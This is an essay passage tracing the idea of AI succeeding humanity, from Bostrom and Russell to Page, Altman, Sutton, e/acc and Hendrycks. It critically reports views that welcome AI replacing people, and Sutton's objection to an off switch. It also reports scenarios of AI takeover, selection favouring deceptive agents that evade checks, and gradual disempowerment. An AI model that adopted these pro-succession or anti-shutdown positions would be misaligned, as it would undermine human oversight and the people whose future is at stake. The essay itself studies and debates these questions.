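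In one of his scenarios, people upload their minds, then replace parts of them with standard modules that do the same work more cheaply. Those who outsource more of their thinking outcompete those who outsource less, until no complete minds of the kind we know remain, and perhaps no consciousness. In another, the minds stay conscious but do nothing except work, because art, jokes, friendship and play no longer help anyone compete.

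This is a direct reply to people who trust evolution, as Moravec and many Extropians did. Moravec hoped that his competing emigrants to space would remain decent, but on Bostrom's account they would keep only whatever paid. (Dan Hendrycks has since applied a similar argument about selection to AI systems.)

Bostrom argued that in some circumstances the only way to prevent this would be for the whole world to agree to steer evolution by changing which kinds of beings prosper. That would require what he calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making authority at the top. But an authority strong enough to stop any competitor from gaining an advantage by giving up consciousness would have few checks on its own mistakes, and it would leave little of the open society that Max More wanted.

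Bostrom returned to the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter about a world with many competing AIs and uploads. He imagined a society with more intricate and intelligent structures than anything on Earth today, but no beings that are conscious or whose welfare matters morally. He called it "a Disneyland with no children", full of "economic miracles and technological awesomeness, with nobody there to benefit".

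The passage illustrates how a civilisation could achieve a great deal and still not be worth having. Experiential successionists have to reject such an unconscious civilisation as a successor, as they do George Eliot's unconscious machines. But Bostrom described it as an extreme case and did not prove that it could exist. It could not exist if every mind capable of running an advanced civilisation must be conscious. The passage also gives no reason to object to successors who are conscious and happy.

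### Russell's obedient machines

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, developed similar worries from inside the profession. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed three principles for designing machines. A machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

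"Preferences" covers everything people care about, including how they want the distant future to go. The machine values its own welfare or existence only where people do.

Uncertainty is there to make the machine accept correction. Russell gives an example in which a robot called Robbie has a plan and does not know how much Harriet, its owner, will like it. As far as Robbie can tell, the plan is worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If it acts at once, the average result is +10. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it lets Harriet decide, there is a 60% chance that she likes the plan, which is then worth +30 on average, and a 40% chance that she switches Robbie off. The expected result is

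0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

So Robbie does better, by its own standard, if it leaves Harriet in control of the switch. The advantage disappears once Robbie is certain what she wants, and it shrinks if she is likely to make mistakes.

A machine that followed Russell's principles could help to replace humanity only if humans preferred that. Neither a desire to live nor a belief that it could judge the future better than humans would lead it to take over. However, it might change people's preferences until they agreed to be replaced, and Russell recognised that machines would have a reason to make people easier to satisfy.

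Russell also made human preferences the *sole* objective, which goes further than the fragility argument requires. Under his design, animals count only as much as people care about them, and the same would be true of a conscious AI. If machines turn out to be moral patients, they would matter morally but, by design, attach no importance to themselves. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior machines in bondage that they enjoyed, but people who share Russell's aims may have some.

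### How human-centred is the rejection?

Apart from Russell, these writers wanted surprisingly little of the future to stay human. Bostrom wrote in an introduction to transhumanist values that current humanity "need not be the endpoint of evolution". In *Superintelligence* he considered an AI that does whatever is morally right, and saw that it might turn humanity into raw material for something more pleasurable. As a compromise, he suggested devoting almost the whole accessible universe to maximising pleasure and keeping a small preserve for ourselves, perhaps the Milky Way.

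Yudkowsky distinguished "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we wish we were, and he most wanted to carry forward the humane. He was certain that something about a good distant future would horrify people today, just as much about America in 2000 would have horrified people from 1800. He also listed defending the six billion people then alive among his main aims, so he did not treat them merely as ancestors.

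Russell seems more attached to people as they are. When Elon Musk and others proposed connecting brains to computers so that humans could keep up, Russell remarked that if we need brain surgery to survive our own technology, we may have made a mistake somewhere.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky can therefore accept heirs who are not human, provided that the heirs have lives worth living and people have had a real say in choosing them, so their disagreement with successionism is narrower than it first appears. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even some AIs that do not share our goals might be acceptable successors. A successionist could accept every step of the fragility argument and still reply that we should try to build machines with rich, varied and conscious lives, because the argument shows how hard this would be but not that it would be wrong.

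This partly supports Torres's complaint that others in the field besides successionists imagine posthumans taking over. But Yudkowsky's procedure starts with the wishes of everyone alive, nearly all of whom presumably want to go on living.

### Carlsmith's criticism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined these ideas in his 2024 essay series, "Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI". He criticizes the ideas but accepts much of the case that AI is dangerous.

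Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* describes an attitude in Yudkowsky's work that combines disbelief in God with a refusal to trust nature or intelligence to produce anything good by default. One of Yudkowsky's examples concerns the old hope that animals would restrain their breeding for the good of the group. Yudkowsky wrote that when a biologist selected beetles for small populations, the adults began eating eggs and larvae, but Carlsmith could not find that result in the paper Yudkowsky cites. Carlsmith also discusses Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide", in which intelligent aliens eat their own suffering children and still approve of this after they become able to change.

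Carlsmith then asks where the distrust should stop. If a small error in a machine's values can ruin the future, a small difference between two people's values might do so too, once those values have developed far from their starting points and the people who hold them have the power to reshape everything. Yudkowsky hoped that human wishes would converge after enough reflection, but the argument that made him doubt machines gives some reason to doubt this as well. Taken to its conclusion, the argument implies that you could safely give control of the future only to yourself, and that you may not be able to trust the person you will become.

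Carlsmith does not conclude that we should let go. He points out that human ethics includes not just a ranking of possible futures but also respect for boundaries, tolerance, fairness and sharing power, which let people live together without first agreeing on what the universe is for. He wants us to treat AIs with some of the same decency, since they may turn out to be moral patients. He also draws on C. S. Lewis's worry in *The Abolition of Man* that a generation able to fix the values of all later ones would exercise a kind of tyranny over them.

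This criticism seems right when applied to anyone who wants to optimize the whole future according to one set of values, and it makes Yudkowsky's steering wheel seem a poor metaphor. But it gives successionists limited support, because the norms that require us to be decent to AIs also forbid AIs, or their builders, to take over without asking. These norms also help only if the AIs respect them too, and according to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence need not do so.

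### Where Yudkowsky and Russell stand now

Yudkowsky has become much less hopeful about building the right machine. In September 2025 he and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems by training them on data and do not understand the results well enough to give them goals that would be safe in a superintelligence. They want an international halt to development. *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a hostile review in the *New Statesman* (Watkins, 2025), credits Yudkowsky with helping to lay the intellectual foundations of the AI industry and notes how dramatically he has changed his mind.

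Yudkowsky remains a transhumanist, however. He favours making humans more intelligent, partly to improve their chances of solving alignment. If that worked, humanity might still have successors, but they would be people who had chosen to change.

Russell signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could do it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported doing it. He said this was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures from companies that admit to a significant chance of causing human extinction. The condition about public support goes beyond safety, because it would apply even if engineers could build a superintelligence that did exactly what they intended.

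## How did the idea return after 2015?

Around 2015, while alignment researchers were explaining why machines might make bad successors, new advocates took up the idea of welcoming them. The earlier advocates included Moravec, a robotics researcher, and the Extropians, who had a magazine and a mailing list. The new ones included a founder of Google and several men who ran or financed AI companies. They made many of their remarks at parties, on podcasts or in one-sentence posts, and other people have often repeated those remarks carelessly.

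### A quarrel at a birthday party

*Life 3.0*, by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark (2017), seems to contain the first published account of the quarrel between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk. Tegmark describes them arguing by a pool one summer night. Page said that digital life was the desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. Musk kept asking how Page could be sure such minds would not destroy everything people care about. Page called him a "specieist", which Tegmark explains as someone who treats life forms as inferior just because they are made of silicon.

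Three later accounts have circulated more widely. Walter Isaacson included the quarrel in his 2023 biography of Musk, drawing on what Musk had told him, and Fortune (2023) and Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'* repeated that account. The New York Times published another in December 2023. In April 2026, Musk told the story under oath after suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, and The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* quotes his testimony.

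| Account | Date of the quarrel | Page's position, as told |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark, 2017 | 2015 | Digital life is the natural and desirable next step |
| Isaacson, 2023 | 2013 | Why would it matter if machines surpassed humans? |
| The New York Times, 2023 | 2015 | Humans will merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence will compete, and the best will win |
| Musk's testimony, 2026 | Not given | It would be fine if AI wiped out all humans, so long as AI survived |

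The difference in dates may be a mistake, or the two men may have had the argument more than once. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. His testimony fits 2015 better, since he and others founded OpenAI that December.

The differences in what Page said matter more. In Tegmark's version, Page expects a good outcome, which is compatible with wanting humans to be around to enjoy it. In Musk's testimony alone, Page accepts that everyone might die. Musk was trying to persuade a jury that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity, so he had a reason to remember Page at his most alarming. The jury rejected his suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but that does not show whether he remembered the conversation correctly. Tegmark wrote much closer to the event. He was not entirely neutral either, because Musk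 had pledged money to an AI safety programme run by Tegmark's institute, but he calls Page eloquent and gives him a reasonable case.

Page does not appear to have told his own side in public. *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026) notes that CNN asked Google for comment after the testimony. The nearest thing to a statement from Page is from 2014, when, according to Fortune, he told the interviewer Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity, because Musk wanted to go to Mars "to back up humanity", which Page called a worthy goal. Wanting a backup of humanity is compatible with welcoming digital heirs, but it is hard to reconcile with thinking that human extinction would be fine.

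There is decent evidence that Page welcomed digital successors, but poor evidence that he was content for them to kill us. Tegmark places him in a tradition of "digital utopians" that began with *Mind Children* and continued with Ray Kurzweil. Page brought Kurzweil to Google in 2012, so he knew someone who held similar ideas, but none of the accounts shows that he had read Moravec.

### Moravec's words in Sutton's slides

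The link to Moravec is much firmer for Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a machine through rewards). Tegmark reports that Sutton passionately defended digital utopianism at a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, some months before the party. The group photograph shows a remarkable audience for such a speech, including Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Russell, Vinge and Robin Hanson.

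Sutton returned to the subject in 2023 in a talk called "AI Succession" at a conference in Shanghai. Moravec had written in *Robot* (1999) that AIs could "displace us from existence". He added that the prospect alarmed him less than it did many people, because he regarded the machines as our progeny, and that we should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Sutton's slides appear to present the passage as a quotation from Moravec, but people who repeat it have dropped the quotation marks, and critics often credit Sutton with the words "displace us from existence".

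The correction matters more for tracing the idea than for judging Sutton, who evidently approved of the words he quoted. Sutton, a leading AI researcher, presented a passage from one of Moravec's books to an audience 24 years after it was published. He added his own argument that the succession is inevitable.

### Altman borrows an image

Sam Altman published his post on merging with machines while he was running OpenAI with Musk. The post is undated on his blog, but Hudson (2017) replied to it on 7 December of that year. The image of humanity as a "biological bootloader" was already three years old. On 3 August 2014, Musk tweeted that he hoped we were not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence. *Superinteligencias futuras* (Alvy, 2015) records, in Spanish, that he added that this was unfortunately becoming more and more probable. Within the previous day, he had recommended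 Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter. The image therefore began as a warning, and probably came from reading that book about the dangers of AI.

Altman, in *The Merge*, used it as a warning too. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Unless we destroy ourselves first, people will build superhuman AI, enhance their own genes and connect their brains to machines.
2. Humans and AIs would then both want to be the dominant species, and only one of them can be.
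3. Two species in that position will come into conflict.
4. The best case is therefore to form a single team whose members all care about one another.

Moravec also thought that humans and machines would compete, but he expected humans to lose and was content with that. Altman wanted to avoid the contest. His second step assumes that AIs will want to dominate, though nobody has to build that desire into them, and his fourth assumes that they would accept us as team-mates. Hudson immediately pointed out that the machines would have to want to bring us along. A merger could also create a new contest between people who had merged and those who had not, as Bernal foresaw in 1929.

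Altman believed that the merge had already started. As evidence, he wrote that our phones tell us what to do and when, that social media feeds determine how we feel, and that he had found himself extremely addicted to the internet. These examples sound more like people losing control of their lives than two species forming a team.

Altman's critics and supporters disagree about whether his preferred outcome would save humanity. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* argues that it would still mean the extinction of our species. That follows if everyone merges and the result no longer counts as human. But Altman's post mentions several kinds of merger, and one of them, close friendship with a chatbot, would leave our biology unchanged. Altman didn't say what would happen to people who declined to merge.

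More recently he has sounded less interested in designing our descendants. The Nation (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. But he has not completely dropped the older idea. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported on his new brain-computer company, Merge Labs. According to The Debrief's *Altman’s Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds*, investors valued it at $850 million before it had fully launched.

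### A hesitation and an essay

In June 2025 Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said the question contained many others. When Douthat asked again whether humanity should survive, Thiel said yes.

The clip of Thiel's pause spread widely, usually without the rest of his answer. He went on to complain that transhumanism aims too low, because it would transform the body while Christianity asks people to transform the soul as well. Someone who hopes for an immortal, transformed body has a real difficulty with the question, since he may not know whether the people he hopes for would count as the human race. Most people would still have said yes first and made distinctions afterwards. The exchange is some evidence that Thiel finds ordinary humanity unsatisfactory,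 but he said nothing in it about wanting AIs to replace us.

A few months later the writer David A. Price called the more straightforward enthusiasts "cheerful apocalyptics" in an essay for The Wall Street Journal. Moravec had described himself with nearly the same adjective in 1989. According to Landymore's summary of the essay in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, Price had known optimists who thought aligning AI would be easy, and pessimists who wanted to stop before it killed us. Now he met people who wondered why it would be such a bad thing if AIs surpassed and eliminated us.

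Price's main example was Sutton, who had recently shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Sutton told him that if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. Most of the disagreement is about whether that condition could ever be true. Price also spoke to Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor".

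Jaron Lanier, who had attacked his colleagues' beliefs about machines in 2000, was one of Price's sources in 2025. He said some AI researchers, whom he did not name, think that a "mind virus" makes people favour humans over AI. In Landymore's account, Price's essay quotes no current head of a major AI company endorsing the view. Landymore's headline refers to industry leaders who secretly hope for our destruction, a much stronger position than Sutton's "OK".

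The idea had also found a more vocal following outside the laboratories. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) discussed the quarrel between Page and Musk alongside effective accelerationism, an online movement that treats technological and market progress as unstoppable. According to Business Insider, its members do not care whether AI replaces humans.

### Musk's bootloader, twelve years on

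In his post of 5 October 2026, Musk called the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition" for a bootloader. He had made much the same forecast twelve years earlier, but his judgement of the outcome had since nearly reversed. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the post as a recasting of his earlier warning and noted that he was still drawing attention to the risks of AI.

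On the harsher reading, Musk would now be satisfied if machines carried on without us. Some of his critics had reached that conclusion before the post. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Zvi thought Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survive, and had decided he would be okay as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. If so, Musk has adopted a view very like the one he attributes to Page.

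On a milder reading, Musk was praising a human achievement and expected people to share in it. In July he told The Economist that his real mission had always been to propagate and preserve human consciousness into the far future, and that Mars was only a vehicle for this, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). This year he also told a podcast by the magazine Tablet that he wanted a future in which humanity and AI both thrive, as Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reports.

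The milder reading fits more of what Musk has said this year, but the harsher one fits the post better. He called the spread of superintelligence "a" success condition, so he may have others, but the condition as he wrote it could be met even if every human were dead. His other remarks, including his reassurances, offer little guidance, since Zvi warns that Musk is an unreliable narrator. Musk could easily settle the matter by saying whether a galaxy full of machines and no people would count as a success.

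Musk is clearer about who will be in charge. Asked in the Economist interview about human authority once AI has moved far beyond us, he replied that it was hard to imagine a chimpanzee in charge. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that he expects AI to exceed the combined intelligence of humanity in about five years and humans to lose meaningful control in ten. He put the chance that AI contributes to our extinction at 10% to 20%, but had concluded that since nobody can stop AI, we may as well keep building it and hope. He said his feelings could go from exhilaration to terror within a day.

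This is close to the tension that Kulveit thinks successionist ideas relieve, between expecting a catastrophe and helping to build the machines that might cause it. The Indian Express reports that when Musk's lawyers in the OpenAI case wanted to question an expert about extinction, the judge remarked that it was ironic for their client to be creating a company in the same field. Kulveit's explanation fits the change in Musk's language, but it remains a guess about his motives.

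### One bundle of ideas?

In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, Torres and Gebru offered a broader explanation for why such similar statements keep coming from the same industry. They argued that a single bundle of ideologies lies behind the race to build artificial general intelligence. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority.

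Torres and Gebru argue that these movements share members, institutions and funders, and that the later ones grew out of the earlier. They also argue that the movements share a vision of a technological utopia in which posthumans or digital minds spread through space. Finally, they trace the bundle back to the eugenics of the early twentieth century, and think it has inherited some of the same discriminatory attitudes, especially about intelligence.

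The evidence for the first part is strong. Yudkowsky and Hanson wrote to the Extropian mailing list and later for the blog from which the rationalist community emerged. Bostrom helped write the Transhumanist Declaration and later supplied longtermists with many of their arguments. Thiel gave money to Yudkowsky's institute. The founders of DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, met Thiel through the institute's annual Singularity Summit, and he became an early investor. Many of the guests at the Puerto Rico conference already knew one another from these circles.

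The link to eugenics is real but proves less. Julian Huxley, whose essay helped to name transhumanism, was a prominent eugenicist. But the eugenics movement of his time wanted to decide who should have children, whereas under More's Extropian principles individuals may decide only for themselves. A critic can reasonably reply that people with a low opinion of ordinary minds may not always let others choose for themselves. Moravec's remark about people being left behind like a rocket stage supports that worry, but confirming it would take evidence of what people believe now, which an origin a century ago cannot provide.

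The thesis has attracted objections from people inside the movements it covers. In a 2023 essay, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes compared it to a conspiracy theory and complained that it erases transhumanism's left-wing tradition, to which Bernal arguably belongs. Hughes ran the main transhumanist organisation for years. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the effective altruist community, argued in *Asterisk* magazine in 2024 that the label lumps together people with very different beliefs and priorities. Many effective altruists, for instance, spend their money on malaria nets and have no particular interest in posthumans.

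These critics seem right that the bundle is too loose to explain what its members do about AI. It includes Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and people who want to build it quickly. Torres answers that this is a disagreement within one movement about how to reach a posthuman future, which is partly true of Yudkowsky, who remains a transhumanist. But if the same ideology can lead people either to build the machines or to try to outlaw them, something else must explain which they choose. Profit and rivalry between companies would probably have produced much of the AI race even without the ideology.

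The bundle also doesn't single out the best-documented route by which successionism spread. Sutton took the idea directly from a roboticist's book, without needing effective altruism or longtermism. Ruby Thelot makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend in *The AI Apocalypse* (2026). Thelot cites Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, and traces today's promise that technology will free the mind from the body to Moravec, Kurzweil and their "more contemporary emissaries".

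### 1988 and now

Moravec's central metaphor of machines as our children has survived well. Altman wrote of designing our own descendants, and Sutton compared building AIs to having children when he spoke to Price. Page reportedly still appealed to evolution, speaking of a next cosmic step. The belief that nobody can stop the process has also survived. In Musk's account, superintelligence spreads to the stars much as Moravec's emigrants did.

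Moravec's idea of a comfortable retirement for humanity has survived only in part. In his plan of the 1990s, taxes on robot companies would pay for it, and human voters would write the companies' laws. Musk promises a "universal high income", and told The Economist that governments could print the money because robots would keep pushing prices down. He gives voters no similar role, since he expects humans to lose control at about the time the abundance arrives. Moravec himself had given up on restraining the machines by then.

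Uploading has largely dropped out of the case for AI successors. For Moravec, it was how individuals could take part in the change, and it allowed him to say that the change was open to everybody. Altman's merger partly preserves this option, as does the merger Page predicts in The New York Times' account. Sutton, in his remarks to Price, and Musk, in his post about the stars, offered individuals no such option. They spoke about the future of the universe without saying what would happen to individual people, so their statements rest more heavily on impersonal value than Moravec's case did.

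The habit of calling opponents prejudiced is more recent, though it has roots in the Extropian list, where people had already wondered whether fear of machine heirs was just a love of our own bodies. Moravec mostly thought people who disliked his future would get used to it. He did not accuse them of a moral failing, whereas Page reportedly accused Musk of one.

The argument now also faces organised opposition from a field of research devoted to keeping an off switch. No such field existed in 1988, so nobody needed to attack the switch, as Sutton did when he asked Price whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Moravec was also describing machines that he thought were about forty years away and that someone else would have to build, whereas Musk owns an AI company and expects them in five years.

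## Is succession inevitable, and would that make it right?

Richard Sutton's 2023 talk "AI Succession" made the clearest recent argument that humanity will have to give way. He has repeated it since in nearly the same words. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it has four parts:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
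2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession is inevitable. But the successors he named were digital intelligence "or augmented humans", so even if every premise is true, people with greatly improved brains could hold the power instead of AIs. He also allowed that the outcome could be good or bad.

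### Testing the premises

People disagree about how to run the world, but governments that disagreed about nearly everything have still restricted particular technologies. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, and nearly every country later gave up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Sutton therefore needs the stronger claim that nobody can coordinate well enough to stop superintelligence.

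That claim is plausible, because a ban has to hold everywhere and every year, and a single breach might end it. If the chance of a breach is 1% a year, a ban has a 37% chance of lasting a century. If the chance is 0.1% a year, that rises to 90%. So a great deal depends on how good the ban is, and people can improve it.

The claim that researchers will figure out intelligence is stronger, since brains show that matter can be intelligent. Yet Sutton was once less sure of it. An undated set of his slides gives human-level AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never arriving. He may have become more confident since then, as he told Patel that all four premises "seem clear and sure to happen".

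We know of no natural limit on intelligence at the human level. But whether researchers go past that level is partly a decision, so this premise depends on the claim that nobody can coordinate to stop them.

The link between intelligence and power is weaker. The cleverest people do not generally run countries. According to the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, although more resources would help it achieve most goals. The Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas raised a related doubt when he appeared with Sutton in Toronto in 2023. He said there were "virtually zero instances" in history of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* This seems wrong if other species count, since humans have wiped out many of them, usually without meaning to. Sutton agreed with him and said he wanted to avoid dominance.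 But if power always goes to the most intelligent, it is hard to see how anyone else could avoid being dominated.

### An age of design

Sutton also places AI in a history of the universe in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. He calls plants, animals and people replicators, because they can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Sutton thinks engineers will understand the minds they design and so will be able to change them faster and in new ways. He expects those minds to then design others.

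Today's AI systems fit this scheme poorly. Developers train them without understanding the results well, as Yudkowsky and Soares complain, so training an AI is more like having a child than designing a bridge. Sutton could reply that he has better systems in mind. He considers large language models a "momentary fixation", according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), an account of his lecture in Singapore.

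Even if he is right about the four stages, the sequence gives no reason to expect that designed minds will replace living ones, because planets did not replace stars and life did not replace planets.

Sutton's recent statements vary in optimism. In the Singapore lecture in June 2025, he said superintelligent agents were several decades away and would be an "unalloyed good". Three months later he accepted that outcomes could be bad and told Patel that any change should be voluntary. In 2026 an interviewer asked him whether humans would become irrelevant if his new company succeeded. He replied, "I don't think that's true at all", according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, and said the world would become more interesting for humans. His answer is compatible with succession only if humans can remain relevant without being in charge.

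He has been more consistent in opposing restrictions. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a 2025 speech in which he criticised limits on computing power, attempts to align AI with people's goals, and open letters calling for a pause. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), he said in Shanghai that September that organisations and people who benefit from fear of AI are stoking it. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

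Sutton has a point about control, since an authority able to stop AI everywhere could abuse its power. But when he urges audiences to resist people who try to stop AI, he seems to accept that they might succeed, because otherwise there would be no need to resist them.

### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, tries to show from physics that succession is inevitable. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, promoted the movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he starts from physicist Jeremy England's work on what England calls dissipative adaptation. England argued that when an outside source of energy drives a collection of particles, they may settle into arrangements that are unusually good at absorbing and giving off that energy.

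Jezos infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and converts it into entropy. He treats evolution, intelligence and capitalism as successive forms of this process. The aim of e/acc is to follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process. It has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Jezos thinks intelligence will have to move to non-biological material to reach the stars.

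The word "exponentially" comes from a real result, which *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) explains. It compares the probability of a path that a system might take with the probability of the same path in reverse:

P(path) / P(reverse path) = e<sup>*Q*/*kT*</sup>

Here *Q* is the heat that the path releases into the surroundings, *T* is their temperature, and *k* is a constant that converts temperature into energy. Suppose a system in state A can move to state B, releasing 10 *kT* of heat, or to state C, releasing 5 *kT*. The move to B is then about 22,000 times as probable as its reverse, and the move to C is about 150 times as probable as its reverse.

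We can't tell from this whether the system is more likely to go to B or to C. There might be a barrier on the way to B that the system almost never crosses. As *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* notes, the equation makes a path more likely than its own reversal, but not necessarily more likely than other routes from the same starting point. Jezos needs to compare different futures, and he can't do that with the equation alone.

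England's own claims are more modest. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), the paper from which e/acc borrows, says that driven systems should "tend" towards organised states suited to the particular energy source driving them. It makes this argument in general theoretical terms, without reference to natural selection, markets or superintelligence. A commenter on *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post about e/acc, quotes England's 2015 warning that the idea should seem "too simple" to be true and that reality is more complicated.

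Jezos also changes what the universe is supposed to favour. Early in the notes, he says that matter converts free energy into entropy, but when he describes the will of the universe, he has civilisations converting free energy into "utility". These are different things, since a forest fire produces a lot of entropy but very little that anybody wants. Physicists can measure only the entropy, so the claim that more of this conversion would be better needs a justification from outside physics.

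He also says we need not worry about "zombie" intelligences, which think without being conscious, because they would be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage. Consciousness does not appear in any of the physics he cites. If he is wrong, accelerating could produce the unconscious civilisation that Bostrom described.

His best argument, which doesn't depend on thermodynamics, is that central authorities see too little of a complex society, rely on crude models of it and suppress the variety it needs to adapt. This is a respectable argument for markets and for light regulation of most technologies. It is weaker when one failed experiment could do permanent harm, because a society has to survive a failure to learn from it.

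### Land and Schmidhuber

Jezos credits the British philosopher Nick Land, who developed accelerationism in the 1990s, with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes an essay in *Aeon* by the philosopher Vincent Lê. According to Lê, Land thinks that capitalism is leading to an artificial superintelligence and to our extinction, and that all we can contribute is to get out of the way. Lê says Land finds it joyous that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future".

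Land at least doesn't pretend that the process serves us, but it is much less clear why anyone should side with it. Lê says that Land is committed to an absolute, inhuman knowledge of reality, but few people value knowledge enough to give up everyone who might enjoy it. Capitalism also depends on laws and property rights that governments enforce, so it is less independent of human decisions than Land's account requires.

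Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, takes a gentler view. He expects AIs to spread through the galaxy, where most of the resources are, and to be interested mainly in one another. He describes humanity as a stepping stone towards greater complexity, with others to follow.

Schmidhuber has also noted that important events seem to arrive at ever shorter intervals. If each gap is half as long as the one before, infinitely many events fit into a finite time. For example, gaps of 40, 20, 10 years and so on add up to 80. His list of events pointed to a climax around 2040. But in his 2006 paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he suggested that the pattern might merely reflect how people remember the past, since we recall recent events in more detail than distant ones. That seems more likely, so the pattern is poor evidence that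 anything will happen in 2040.

### How humans could lose without a takeover

There are better reasons to expect succession than thermodynamics, and some of the people who give them want to prevent it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that, because it tends to produce selfish behaviour, the most influential AIs would then have little interest in human values. Selection requires only that AIs vary, that some traits carry over from one generation to the next, and that some AIs spread better than others.

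He gives the example of two AI agents working for rival companies. One has instructions never to break the law and the other only to avoid getting caught. The second has more options and will generally do better, so other companies copy it. As agents perform well for months or years, managers stop checking their work and give them vaguer goals, bank accounts and power over staff. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to those that do. Even if some developers build altruistic AIs, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

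A small advantage can be enough for a minority of agents to become the majority. Suppose 1% of agents have weak constraints and their numbers grow 10% faster per generation than those of other agents. After 50 generations they make up 54% of the total, and after 100 they make up more than 99%. Hendrycks thinks AIs could go through many generations in minutes.

In the same calculation, the weakly constrained agents would stay at 1% if fines or lost customers cancelled their 10% advantage. Dog breeders have produced gentle animals by choosing which ones reproduce, and buyers of AI might similarly choose obedient systems. Hendrycks would answer that selection also favours agents that deceive their buyers. He still proposes countermeasures, including designing AIs' motivations carefully and building institutions that reward cooperation, so he evidently does not think the outcome is inevitable.

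*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how humans could lose influence even if no AI set out to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people. Losing influence in one area also makes it harder to keep in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their money to influence governments.

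This fixes the weakest of Sutton's premises. Power could flow to AIs that never sought it, because every company and government found it useful to hand over a little more. People might be able to use their remaining votes and property to protect themselves for a while, as Moravec hoped in his pension plan, but they would have to act while these still gave them real power.

### Can anyone slow it down?

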